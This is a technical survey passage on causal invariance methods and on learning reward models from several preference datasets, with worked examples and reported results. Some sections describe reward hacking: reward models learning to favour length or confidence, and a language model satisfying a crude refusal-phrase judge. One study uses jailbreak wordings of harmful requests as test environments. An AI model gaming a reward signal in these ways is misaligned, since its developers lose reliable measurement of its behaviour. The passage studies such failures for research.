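*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared methods on seven collections of images, each drawn from several environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote the IRM paper, tuned every method under the same rules, and no method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. The comparison shows that some earlier gains came from tuning the new methods more carefully than the baseline.

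One reply is that ordinary training should do well on such benchmarks. Arjovsky and colleagues had already argued that when people label an image by looking at it, the image causes the label, and the relation between them is much the same everywhere. A flexible network with enough data can then learn this relation without any penalty. IRM should help more when the label comes from another source, such as a biopsy used to label an X-ray. Kamath and colleagues also cite an argument by Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2021) that IRM can have an advantage only if the environments' inputs overlap substantially.

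In the second reply, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many of the benchmarks cannot show the benefit of removing spurious features. In these benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in the test environment. If the test had reversed an important spurious relation, as the coloured digits do, models that exploited it would have been more accurate in training but less accurate in the test. This is a good reason not to treat the benchmark results as a refutation of IRM, but it is not evidence that IRM works on the tasks where such reversals occur.

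In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) avoided the problem of learning features by using tabular data. They studied 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education, and selected the features that plausibly cause each outcome. In every task, models that used all features were more accurate than models that used only the causal ones, both in the original environment and in new ones. The causal models' accuracy also fell by at least as much when the environment changed. Methods designed to find causal or invariant predictors did no better than ordinary models trained on the selected causes.

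Nastl and Hardt selected the features using background knowledge, and some may not be causes, although they found the same pattern when they varied the selection. Their results also fit the theory. As in the anchor regression example, predictions from the true effect are more accurate only under large shifts, and the results suggest that real populations often differ too little for that. The results provide little evidence about whether an analyst who wants to intervene can do without the causal effect.

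As of 2026, the case for invariant risk minimization (IRM) as a general way to improve predictions is weak. It has worked in constructed tasks where a strong spurious relation reverses, and its guarantees cover linear models with many environments. An analyst who uses it on text or images needs a separate test in which the suspected spurious feature changes.

### Recovering the variables behind the measurements

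IRM learns only the features that help to predict one outcome. Causal representation learning aims to recover all the hidden variables Z behind the raw data X, together with their causal graph. It assumes that these variables, which may cause one another, produce the data through an unknown function, X = f(Z).

No method can recover Z exactly, because the raw data don't determine the units or the order of the variables. Researchers therefore describe Z as "identified up to" a type of transformation, meaning that any two models that fit the data differ by at most a transformation of that type. Suppose photographs depend on the brightness of a lamp and the position of an object. If the variables are identified up to permutation and scaling, a method might return position as its first feature and three times brightness as its second. Each feature still corresponds to something an experimenter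 could change. If they are identified only up to a linear mixture, the method might return the sum and difference of brightness and position. Setting the sum to a new value is not a well-defined intervention, because different combinations of brightness and position give the same sum.

Data from a single source usually can't rule out such mixtures. If brightness and position are independent Gaussian variables with the same variance, their sum and difference are also independent and Gaussian, so we can't tell from the data which pair is the original. Interventions can help distinguish them. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) considers the case in which f is a polynomial that never maps two values of Z to the same X. Observational data then identify Z up to a linear mixture and a shift. Suppose an experimenter then fixes the lamp's brightness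 in another environment while the position continues to vary. Any mixture that includes the position also varies there, so a feature that stays constant must depend on brightness alone. One such intervention for each hidden variable identifies all of them up to order, scale and shift. Interventions that change a variable without fixing it give a weaker result, in which some recovered features remain mixtures.

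Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, assume no particular form for f or the causal mechanisms, and they don't assume that the analyst knows which variable each intervention affects. But they need perfect interventions, which cut a variable off from its usual causes. With two hidden variables, observational data and one intervention on each variable are enough, except in finely tuned cases. For more variables, their theorem uses two different interventions on each, and the analyst must know which two datasets come from interventions on the same variable. The result identifies the causal graph, and it identifies each variable up to an invertible, possibly non-linear change of scale.

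Data from hospitals or cities fall far short of these requirements, because several mechanisms usually differ at once and none of the changes is a perfect intervention. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) built an optical experiment whose true causal variables they controlled, and tested representative methods on it. None of the methods recovered the variables. Most also failed on a simpler synthetic version of the data, so messy measurements cannot be the only reason. Even when a theorem shows that the variables are identifiable, a method may not find them with the data and optimisation available.

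### How many environments a causal graph needs

Non-linear independent component analysis (ICA) is the special case of this problem in which the hidden variables, called sources, are independent. In general, it requires a number of environments proportional to the number of sources. By contrast, *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (Montagna, 2026) shows that a base environment and two others are enough to find a causal graph if the variables themselves are measured, regardless of the number of variables or the form of the mechanisms.

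ICA and causal discovery are connected because the noise terms in a structural causal model act as sources, and the measured variables are a non-linear function of them. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the noises with respect to the measured variables. A zero in row i and column j means that variable j is not a direct cause of variable i, so the pattern of zeros gives the graph. Finding the graph requires only this pattern at one point, whereas ICA has to recover the whole function.

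Montagna uses the point at which every noise equals its average. There, the matrix of second derivatives of the log density changes between the base environment and another by

JᵀΩJ,

where Ω is a diagonal matrix that records how much the variance of each noise changed. One such equation leaves many candidates for J, much as one covariance matrix fits many causal models. A second environment in which the noises changed in different proportions excludes all but reorderings and rescalings of the rows. The assumption that no variable indirectly causes itself then settles the order.

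The theorem requires strong assumptions. The noises must be Gaussian, although Montagna argues that a weaker condition may be enough. The variance of every noise must change while all mechanisms stay the same. There must also be no hidden common causes, so the theorem doesn't help with an unmeasured confounder such as motivation in the training example. Still, the theorem shows how much depends on the assumptions, since the simulations by Guo and colleagues used thousands of environments.

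Montagna tested the result on synthetic data. With two variables and 2,000 records per environment, the procedure nearly always found the right causal direction from three environments, including for mechanisms where data from a single source cannot identify it. In linear models, it recovered the causal order of up to 50 variables. With non-linear mechanisms, performance fell quickly as variables were added, and the tests included at most five.

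### Does robustness require a causal model?

Arjovsky and colleagues start from causal structure and hope to obtain robust predictions. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) argue from robustness to causal structure. They prove that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment, in the sense that an observer could reconstruct one from its decisions.

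A simplified case shows how. An agent guesses whether a person will find a job and scores a point if it is right. It is told that with probability q the authorities will bar the person from working, and that otherwise they will enrol the person in training and let events take their course. The best guess is "job" as long as

(1 − q) · P(job | do(training)) > 1/2.

Suppose an agent that always guesses optimally switches to "no job" when q passes 1/3. The two sides are equal at that point, so the probability of a job after enforced training must be 3/4. An observer can find more probabilities of this kind by varying which variables the shifts affect, and can use them to work out the causal graph of all the variables that matter to the agent's score. If the agent's decisions are only close to optimal, the reconstructed model is approximate and becomes more accurate as the decisions improve.

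The proof assumes that the agent is told what has shifted and that its decisions don't affect the variables it is trying to predict. IRM instead looks for one fixed predictor that works in environments nobody has described. The theorem also applies only if the agent makes good decisions under a very wide range of interventions, many of which would never occur naturally. A model can therefore do well in all the environments of a benchmark, as the models with non-causal features did in Nastl and Hardt's study, without having learned what causes what.

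## Preference datasets as environments for a reward model

A reward model has to find the relevant features in raw text, as an image classifier has to find the animal among the pixels. Developers train a language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the reward model has learned to favor length instead of correctness, the language model will learn to write long answers. Developers often have several preference datasets, collected from different raters with different prompts and instructions, and each could serve as an environment.

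### What comparisons can identify

In a preference dataset, raters see a prompt x and two responses, y and y′, and choose the one they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952, links these choices to a reward function r:

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If the rewards are equal, each response wins half the time. A difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of winning, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The difference is the log-odds that the higher-reward response wins, so training a reward model amounts to logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

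Preference labels identify only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. Suppose two answers to a medical question have rewards of 3 and 1, and two poems written for another prompt have rewards of 0 and −2. Rewards of 103 and 101 for the medical answers would produce the same labels, because adding any function of the prompt to r leaves these differences unchanged. So we can't tell from the labels whether the better medical answer is better than the better poem.

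Chains of comparisons must also connect the responses. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the classical result that the rewards of a fixed set of items are identifiable up to a constant if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. In practice almost every response is new, so a reward model has to rely on features that responses share.

The Bradley–Terry model is itself an assumption. If two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, no rewards fit, because the three reward differences would all have to be positive and yet add up to zero. The model fits best when it gives all three the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that such cycles arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons.

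### Texts as treatments

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar frame reward modelling as a causal problem. The treatment is the prompt and the two responses, and the outcome is the label. The question is which response a rater would prefer if somebody else had chosen the texts. The usual three assumptions identify the answer, but one of them, overlap, is unrealistic for whole texts because most occur only once.

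They therefore assume that a limited number of latent features, such as truthfulness, tone and length, capture everything in the texts that affects the reward. Overlap then has to hold only for combinations of features, and labels on old texts can predict the label on a new text with the same features. Features of the prompt matter too, even though a constant bonus for a prompt cancels out. For example, raters may value conciseness more in a summary than in a story.

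A rater's objective can be a confounder, as expertise was in the earlier example of medical experts. Assigning prompts to raters at random would remove this confounding, but the raters would still have different objectives, and a single reward model would average over them.

Correlated features cause trouble even without confounding. To measure this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses from 0 to 5 on several qualities. They defined the reward as a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score and computed the labels from it. The reward models saw the texts and labels but not the scores. Each training set had 15,000 pairs, and the sets differed in how strongly an advantage in truthfulness went together with an advantage in instruction-following:

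| Training correlation | Accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation | Accuracy on pairs where the two features conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

In the last column, one response is more truthful and the other follows the instructions better. Only these pairs show how much weight each feature has. If the features are Gaussian, such pairs make up half of all pairs at a correlation of 0, but only 14% at 0.9. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so ordinary training on it resembles the third row.

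Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the decline as a statistical problem, not a failure of identification, because some conflicting pairs remain even at 0.9, and with unlimited data these would reveal the weights. A second dataset in which the features conflict more often would therefore help.

Their other experiment makes the objective a confounder. It uses HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters judged one group of pairs for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The two groups also have different kinds of prompts. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) had added synthetic labels that judge each pair by the other objective, which made it possible to vary how often prompt type and objective matched. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained three reward models on 30,000 pairs at a time, giving them the objective but not the prompt type. The table shows accuracy on mismatched pairs,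 such as a request for help that a rater judges for harmlessness:

| Training pairs in which prompt type and objective match | Basic model | Separate output for each objective | Separate outputs and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversarial training discourages features that a second network could use to predict the objective. It helps when the training data include some mismatched pairs. When prompt type and objective always coincide in training, all three models score 64% to 68% on matched pairs but below 55% on mismatched pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

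The last row matches the composition of the original HH-RLHF, which is in effect two preference datasets with different prompts and different objectives. Knowing which dataset a pair came from doesn't help, because the prompts and objectives change together. The experiment is also easier than most real situations, in which nobody has recorded the rater's objective.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that data from several environments may allow identification under weaker assumptions than theirs, but they leave reward learning from several datasets to future work. A small example shows what that work would have to assume.

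### Correctness and length in two datasets

Suppose each pair contains one correct and one incorrect response, of different lengths and in random order. Let c be 1 if the first response is correct and −1 if the second is, and let l be 1 if the first is longer and −1 if the second is. The longer response is correct in 90% of the pairs in the first dataset and 60% in the second.

The table considers four kinds of raters. It gives the log-odds that they prefer the first response, followed by the share of labels that two simple rules would match in the first and second datasets:

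| Raters | Log-odds, first dataset | Log-odds, second dataset | "Prefer the correct response" | "Prefer the longer response" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only correctness | 2c | 2c | 88%, 88% | 80%, 58% |
| Also reward length | 2c + l | 2c + l | 93%, 86% | 88%, 68% |
| Have different objectives | 2c | −2l | 88%, 42% | 80%, 12% |
| Differ only in noise | 2c + l | c + l/2 | 93%, 74% | 88%, 64% |

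When raters reward only correctness, they follow σ(2c) and choose the correct response 88% of the time. The longer response wins when it is correct and the rater chooses well, or when it is incorrect and the rater errs:

First dataset: 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.80
Second dataset: 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.58

Comparing the datasets shows that length is a spurious feature here. The first dataset would have been enough to show this if it had included labels for which responses were correct. In the 10% of pairs where the longer response is wrong, raters still choose the correct one 88% of the time, so a regression on length and correctness would give length a weight of zero.

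The second dataset is useful because a reward model has to judge correctness from the text. Suppose it identifies the correct response in only 85% of pairs, with errors unrelated to length. Choosing the response that looks correct then matches 77% of labels in both datasets, less than the 80% that length achieves in the first. When the response that looks correct is also the shorter one, it is preferred 41% of the time in the first dataset and 72% in the second. Ordinary training on the first dataset would therefore favour length whenever length and apparent correctness conflict. Only the rule based on apparent correctness is stable across the datasets, and it stops being stable if long answers tend to look correct when they aren't.

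Invariant causal prediction would find no causes in this example. Because the responses are in random order, the first one wins half the time in both datasets, so the empty set passes the test. The same would happen with any preference datasets that randomize the order. An analyst needs a method that searches for the invariant rule that predicts best.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show theoretically, in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, that the features that determine the reward are identifiable up to an invertible transformation, even if nobody has recorded them, when conditions they call variability, invariance and sufficiency hold. They give response length as an example of a feature that does not influence the true reward. Whether length influences the labels depends on the raters.

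### When raters reward length

Suppose raters in both datasets follow σ(2c + l), where c represents correctness and l represents length. In both datasets, a correct response wins 95% of the time if it is longer and 73% if it is shorter. Given correctness alone, it wins 93% of the time in the first dataset and 86% in the second, because the correct response is longer more often in the first. An invariance-based method will therefore reject the rule based on correctness alone and keep length as a predictor.

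This is the right answer to the causal question, because length now causes the labels. If the developers want a reward model that ignores length, requiring invariance is counterproductive, and they will only find more evidence that length matters if they add datasets from similar raters. They could fit both features and then delete the length term, which leaves 2c. But they would delete it because of their own aims, and this is simple only because length is easy to measure and its contribution is additive.

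### When raters have different objectives

Now suppose raters in the first dataset judge correctness and those in the second judge brevity. A response that is correct but longer wins 88% of the time in the first dataset and 12% in the second. Neither correctness nor length, alone or together, has a stable relation to the labels, so the only invariant rule is to predict 50% for every pair.

Raters' objectives can also differ only in part between datasets. If raters follow σ(2c + l) in the first dataset and σ(2c − l) in the second, the preference probabilities differ, but correctness adds the same amount to the log-odds in both. This is effect-invariance on the log-odds scale. An analyst who gives each dataset its own weight for length can recover the shared weight for correctness.

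Pooling the datasets without recording which one each pair came from would hide this. With equal numbers of pairs from each dataset, the correct response would win 86% of the time when it is longer and 91% when it is shorter. Raters would appear to slightly prefer shorter responses, when in fact half of them strongly prefer shorter responses and the other half prefer longer ones.

Different objectives within a single dataset are harder to detect. If half the raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pairwise comparison comes out at 50%. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. If each rater compares only one pair, no amount of data can distinguish these two populations, even though half the raters in the second put B first and nobody in the first does. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a general result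 by Qin and colleagues that identifying the distribution of preferences requires rankings of three or more responses.

### When raters differ only in noise

Raters in the second dataset may have the same objectives but work in a hurry. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the preference probability as σ(μ/s), where μ is the average difference in quality and s is the scale of the noise. Doubling s halves both coefficients, from 2c + l to c + l/2. The raters are still more likely to choose the same response in every pair, but they now choose a correct, longer response 82% of the time instead of 95%.

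A test that requires equal probabilities would reject invariance here. It is better to give each dataset its own scale and check whether the weights have the same ratio, which is 2 to 1 in both. The scale of the reward remains unidentified, because noisier raters and raters who care half as much about everything would produce the same labels. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of travel decisions, describes the same equivalence for people choosing routes. If only one feature matters, there is no ratio to check, so an analyst can't tell noise from a weaker interest in that feature.

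Some carelessness changes the ratio of the weights as well as their scale. If 30% of labels in the second dataset were random clicks, the weights would be about 1.08 and 0.41, a ratio of 2.6, and the raters would seem to care relatively more about correctness than those in the first dataset.

The noise may also vary between responses, for example because some are hard to judge. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that pairwise labels then can't identify both the average reward and its standard deviation. The remedy is to ask raters whether each response, judged on its own, exceeds each of two fixed standards. Suppose the perceived reward is Gaussian, and 84% of raters place a response above a standard of 0 and 50% place it above a standard of 1. Its average reward is then 1, and its standard deviation is about 1.

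### What raters choose and what developers want

All these calculations concern the causes of labels, but developers usually care about other things, such as whether answers are true or whether raters would still prefer them after checking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a rater who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. If raters in every dataset do this, confidence is a stable cause of the labels, and invariance methods give no reason to remove it.

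*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) makes the difficulty precise by separating the reward from attention and defaults. In a simple form, the log-odds of choosing one response over another are

β(v − v′) + d,

where v and v′ are the values a rater would assign after careful thought, β is how much attention the rater pays, and d is a default, such as choosing the longer answer. Whatever values and attention we assume, some default d reproduces the observed log-odds. A larger model or more labels of the same kind can't resolve this.

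A second dataset could be used to find which answer raters value more when they are careful, if only their attention differed. Suppose 62% of raters in the first dataset prefer a long, wrong answer to a short, correct one (log-odds of about 0.5). In the second, raters must check the facts before answering, and 38% choose the long answer (log-odds of about −0.5). If checking increases β and leaves the values and the default d unchanged, the fall can come only from the term containing β. Raters therefore value the long answer less than the short one when they are careful, even though most raters in the first dataset chose it. As in causal Dantzig, comparing the two sources cancels an unwanted term that is the same in both. The argument fails if being told to check facts also makes raters suspicious of long answers, because d then changes too.

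The datasets most useful to developers may be those whose raters worked under different, documented conditions. If the raters were hurried in every dataset, the datasets could agree closely and still produce a reward model that rewards the wrong thing.

### Learning rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from what an agent does, offers the clearest theorems on identifying rewards from several environments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent that moves between states by choosing actions. The agent chooses better actions more often, but with some randomness, whose scale is λ. Let π(a|s) be the probability of action a in state s, T(s′|s, a) the probability that this action leads to state s′, and γ the weight on the future. The rewards that fit the behaviour are

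f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_{s′} T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where v(s) is the value of being in state s, including everything that may follow. Behaviour in one environment does not determine v. Any function v gives a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 40 numbers, but the behaviour supplies only 30, so one number per state remains free.

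Suppose a walker can take a paved path to a café or a grass path to a bench, and takes the paved one 88% of the time. With λ = 1 and no discounting, the paved path and the café together are worth 2 more than the alternative. The walker may like pavement, coffee or both. Now suppose that in another park the paved path leads to the bench and the grass path to the café, and the walker takes each path half the time. If p is the extra value of pavement and k that of the café, then

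p + k = 2
p − k = 0,

so each is worth 1.

Cao and colleagues prove in general that if two agents have the same reward and their environments differ enough, their behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant. The environments may differ in where actions lead or in how much weight the agents put on the future. The precise condition is that if changes to the two value functions alter the implied rewards in the same way in both environments, at least one of those changes must be the addition of a constant. When the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated behaviour can cause large errors in the reward.

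Earlier, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) showed that an observer free to choose any environment can approximate a reward on d states using a number of environments that grows only with the logarithm of d.

More recent work studies how to choose environments when demonstrations are hard to obtain. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) presents a method that first observes an expert in each available environment, then repeatedly picks the environment that would be most informative about parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In the experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that transferred equally well. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin et al., 2026)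 also selects environments, and compares kinds of feedback. Demonstrations narrowed down the reward most when there were only five queries, but pairwise comparisons did so when feedback was unlimited. Even unlimited feedback from one environment left some ambiguity about the reward.

These results require both agents to have the same reward and the observer to know the scale of their randomness. Villin and colleagues show that a wrong scale adds an error proportional to the expert's resulting suboptimality. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies the case where the experts' weights on future rewards are unknown. In its toy problem with two experts, every combination of weights had a reward that explained both experts' behaviour, but about 40% of these rewards generalised badly to new tasks.

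The main theorem also doesn't carry over directly to preference datasets. Treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. If nothing follows the response, γ is zero and the formula becomes

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s).

The free term v(s) is the arbitrary function of the prompt in the Bradley–Terry model. A second environment can't remove it by changing which state follows an action, because no state follows one here. In inverse reinforcement learning, the second environment separates immediate rewards from future ones, whereas a second preference dataset has to separate features of the same text. The raters may also differ between the two datasets.

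Choosing informative environments applies better to preference data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend that developers generate pairs of responses that differ in a single feature, instead of relying on the pairs users happen to produce. In the example with correctness and length, the shorter response is correct in only about 100 of 1,000 pairs from the first dataset. A developer who writes the pairs can make the shorter response correct in all 1,000, or keep correctness fixed and vary only length. The developer could then quickly learn whether raters reward length, and decide whether the reward model should.

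## What invariance methods have achieved for reward models

The most direct way to use several preference datasets would be to train one reward model on all of them and require the same rule to predict the labels in each, but most of the tested methods work differently. Some infer groups within a single dataset or transfer a reward model from a labelled domain to an unlabelled one. Others reword the same request or split a model's internal features into causal and spurious ones. Researchers usually report that these methods give higher accuracy or better responses, and sometimes that they reduce sensitivity to a bias named in advance. Neither result shows that the data identify what raters reward, because a model can improve in these ways for other reasons.

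### Testing a reward model on other datasets

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, treat each preference dataset as an environment. They study reward models that score answers to questions about images, using three datasets (VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V) whose makers collected answers and labels in different ways. They assume that the labels in all three favor faithful and helpful answers, so that some common representation predicts the labels in each. This assumption excludes raters with different objectives.

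Li and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of the three datasets, starting from InternVL2-8B, a model that handles images and text. Average accuracy was 91.4% on new pairs from the training dataset but only 68.1% on pairs from the other two. The model trained on POVID got every pair right in its own test set but only 47.8% right on one of the other datasets, which is worse than guessing.

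Much of the gap arises because a model can often pick the better answer without looking at the image. When Li and colleagues removed the images from both training and testing, accuracy within each dataset fell by only 1.2 points on average. POVID creates rejected answers by inserting invented details into good ones, so a model can learn to reject stray descriptions without checking the image, but this rule fails on other datasets.

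Length is also an unreliable guide to which answer is preferred. The preferred answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs and 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs. An invariance method could use this reversal to learn to ignore length, but ordinary training could too. In a pool with equal numbers of pairs from each dataset, the preferred answer would be longer only 53% of the time, so a model would gain little from relying on length even without an invariance penalty. An experiment that adds datasets therefore needs to compare the method with ordinary training on the same pooled pairs to show that invariance improved generalisation. Length is not the only shortcut, since text-only models stayed accurate on their own datasets after Li and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test sets.

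Their remedy uses one dataset at a time. Alongside the main model, they train a copy that never sees the images, and they multiply the main model's loss on each pair by the weight

L_text / (L_main + L_text),

where L_main and L_text are the two models' losses on that pair. Suppose the main model gives the preferred answer a 90% chance, which is a loss of 0.11. If the copy also gives it 90%, the weight is 0.5. If the copy gives it only 10%, its loss is 2.3 and the weight rises to 0.96. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the text alone gets wrong.

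Reweighting raised average accuracy on the other datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the training dataset fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. The reward models also became better at choosing among 64 candidate answers. On MM-Vet, a test of image understanding, InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 without selection, 39.9 when the ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V chose the answers, and 44.5 when the reweighted model chose them.

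These results are good evidence of robustness to one specific bias, reliance on text. But the three datasets are compared only when a model trained on one is tested on another, never during training. The method also gives less weight to pairs whose labels can be predicted from the text alone, even when the text gives raters a good reason for their choice. For example, raters may care about clarity, which they can judge without the image, and the reweighting reduces the influence of pairs decided by clarity.

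### Making two domains look alike

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, consider a developer who has preference labels in one domain, such as English, but only unlabelled text in another, such as Korean. Their method, DIAL, trains a reward model on the English labels while making the model's internal features for the two languages hard to tell apart. A second network, the critic, estimates the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of features, which is the smallest average distance the points of one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. The reward model minimises its loss on the English preferences plus this distance.

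| Transfer | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese (accuracy) | 62.1% | 66.1% | about 66% |
| Clean to noisy English (accuracy) | 67.1% | 70.3% | about 73% |
| Ten labelled examples to a full dataset (accuracy) | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Short arguments to long essays (rank correlation) | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

In the first row, DIAL does as well as a model trained on labels in the target language. In the last row, two simpler ways of regularising the reward model had slightly higher rank correlations than DIAL, at 0.562 and 0.558.

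For the language experiment, Wu and Choudhury machine-translated English Reddit posts into Korean, so the preferences are those of people who read the English posts. The experiment shows that a reward model can apply those preferences to Korean text, but not that Korean readers share them.

DIAL's invariance also differs from that of invariant causal prediction, which concerns the relation between features and outcome. DIAL pushes the features toward having the same distribution in both domains. If 80% of the source responses are correct but only 50% of the target responses are, a feature that measures correctness has a different distribution in each domain, and DIAL's distance term discourages the model from using it. This problem doesn't arise with the translated posts, because they come from the same forums as the English ones.

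Wu and Choudhury prove that

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) × Wasserstein distance,

where K limits how fast the reward can change as the text changes. The theorem assumes that the same true reward applies in both domains. It also concerns the distance between the texts themselves, which training cannot change. Training reduces the distance between features, and a small distance there guarantees much less.

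Suppose a feature is 1 for correct English answers and incorrect Korean ones, and −1 for the rest. If half the answers in each language are correct, the feature has the same distribution in both. If raters always choose the correct answer, the feature predicts every English label correctly but gets every Korean pair wrong. DIAL's objective cannot exclude this feature, because it includes no Korean labels. A language model that already knows both languages probably learns a feature that marks correct answers in both more easily than this reversed one, and the results suggest that it did. So DIAL has improved accuracy in new domains, but its success depends on what the language model learned beforehand as well as on the invariance objective.

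### Groups inferred during training

An earlier project tried to do without named domains. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, adapted environment inference to the reinforcement learning that follows reward modelling. A classifier sorts the responses into two groups so that the groups' average rewards differ as much as possible. The language model then maximises

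average reward − β × variance of the group averages.

The method alternates between these steps throughout training. It also adjusts the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model, strengthening it for responses that probably belong to the high-reward group and weakening it for the others.

Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF and on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. Human evaluators compared the results with those of standard reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed penalty:

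| Task | New method better | Tie | Standard method better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 38.7% | 35.5% | 25.8% |
| Requests for help | 28.5% | 60.7% | 10.8% |
| Summaries | 37.1% | 42.7% | 20.2% |

Most of the gain seems to come from the group penalty. With GPT-4 as the judge, the method led by 14.5 points on harmful requests, but by only 1 point when Zheng and colleagues removed the group penalty and kept the adjustable one. On harmful requests, the method had only a small lead over direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Human evaluators preferred the method 30.5% of the time and direct preference optimisation 26.5%.

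However, this kind of invariance cannot correct the reward model, because the same reward model scores both groups. If it overrates long answers everywhere, a language model that answers every prompt at length can earn equally high rewards in both groups and satisfy the constraint. The groups also reflect how easily the language model earns rewards, not who labelled the data or why. The experiments therefore show that evaluators liked the responses better, but they do not test what the preference labels identify.

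### Several wordings of one request

A language model may refuse a harmful request stated plainly but comply when the same request comes inside a role-play. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, use different wordings of one request as environments. Because they construct every version from the same underlying intent, they know much more about how the environments differ than an analyst working with two existing datasets.

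For each intent, some versions are multiple-choice or true-or-false questions that software can mark. Others are open requests, including common "jailbreak" wordings meant to get round a model's safety training. Another language model has to judge the responses to these, which makes their rewards less reliable and easier to game than those from software marking.

This makes the variance penalty of risk extrapolation risky. Let R₁ be the error rate on multiple-choice versions and R₂ the error rate on open ones. Penalising the variance means minimising

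(R₁ + R₂)/2 + λ(R₁ − R₂)²/4.

The gap narrows if the model improves on the open versions, but also if it gets worse on the multiple-choice ones. With R₁ = 10% and R₂ = 50%, extra multiple-choice errors lower this objective whenever λ is above 2.5.

Wang and colleagues' method, anchor invariance regularisation (AIR), treats the score on the reliable versions as a fixed target and penalises only the scores on the open versions for departing from it. The penalty applies in both directions, so it also discourages suspiciously high scores.

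Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, on safety requests, moral choices and school mathematics. They then tested it on prompts that they had produced with different models and procedures. The table gives the share of intents for which the model handled every version correctly:

| Training | Safety | Moral choices | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13.7% | 14.7% | 40.7% |
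| With the variance penalty | 8.8% | 3.7% | 42.5% |
| With AIR | 60.8% | 47.8% | 61.1% |

The variance penalty made results worse on safety and moral choices, where the open versions have unreliable rewards. It made little difference in mathematics, where software can check most answers. AIR improved results in all three areas, but with a different reinforcement learning algorithm it lowered the mathematics figure from 54.9% to 51.3%.

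In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the judge for the open versions with a crude rule that gave full marks for apologetic phrases typical of a refusal. The models trained with and without AIR both learned to satisfy the rule, but according to a stricter judge, only the one trained with AIR also learned to respond safely.

This is strong evidence of robustness to rewording, though in a language model rather than a reward model. Expecting equal scores across versions requires an extra assumption. Picking the right option is usually easier than writing a good reply, so a model that understands both versions equally well may still deserve different scores on them.

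The same imbalance can arise between preference datasets. If raters checked the facts in one dataset and hurried through another, a penalty on unequal losses could make the reward model worse at predicting the careful labels. Using the careful dataset as the anchor would remove that incentive, but the developer would have to know which dataset was labeled carefully and couldn't learn this from the labels alone.

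### Splitting the features in two

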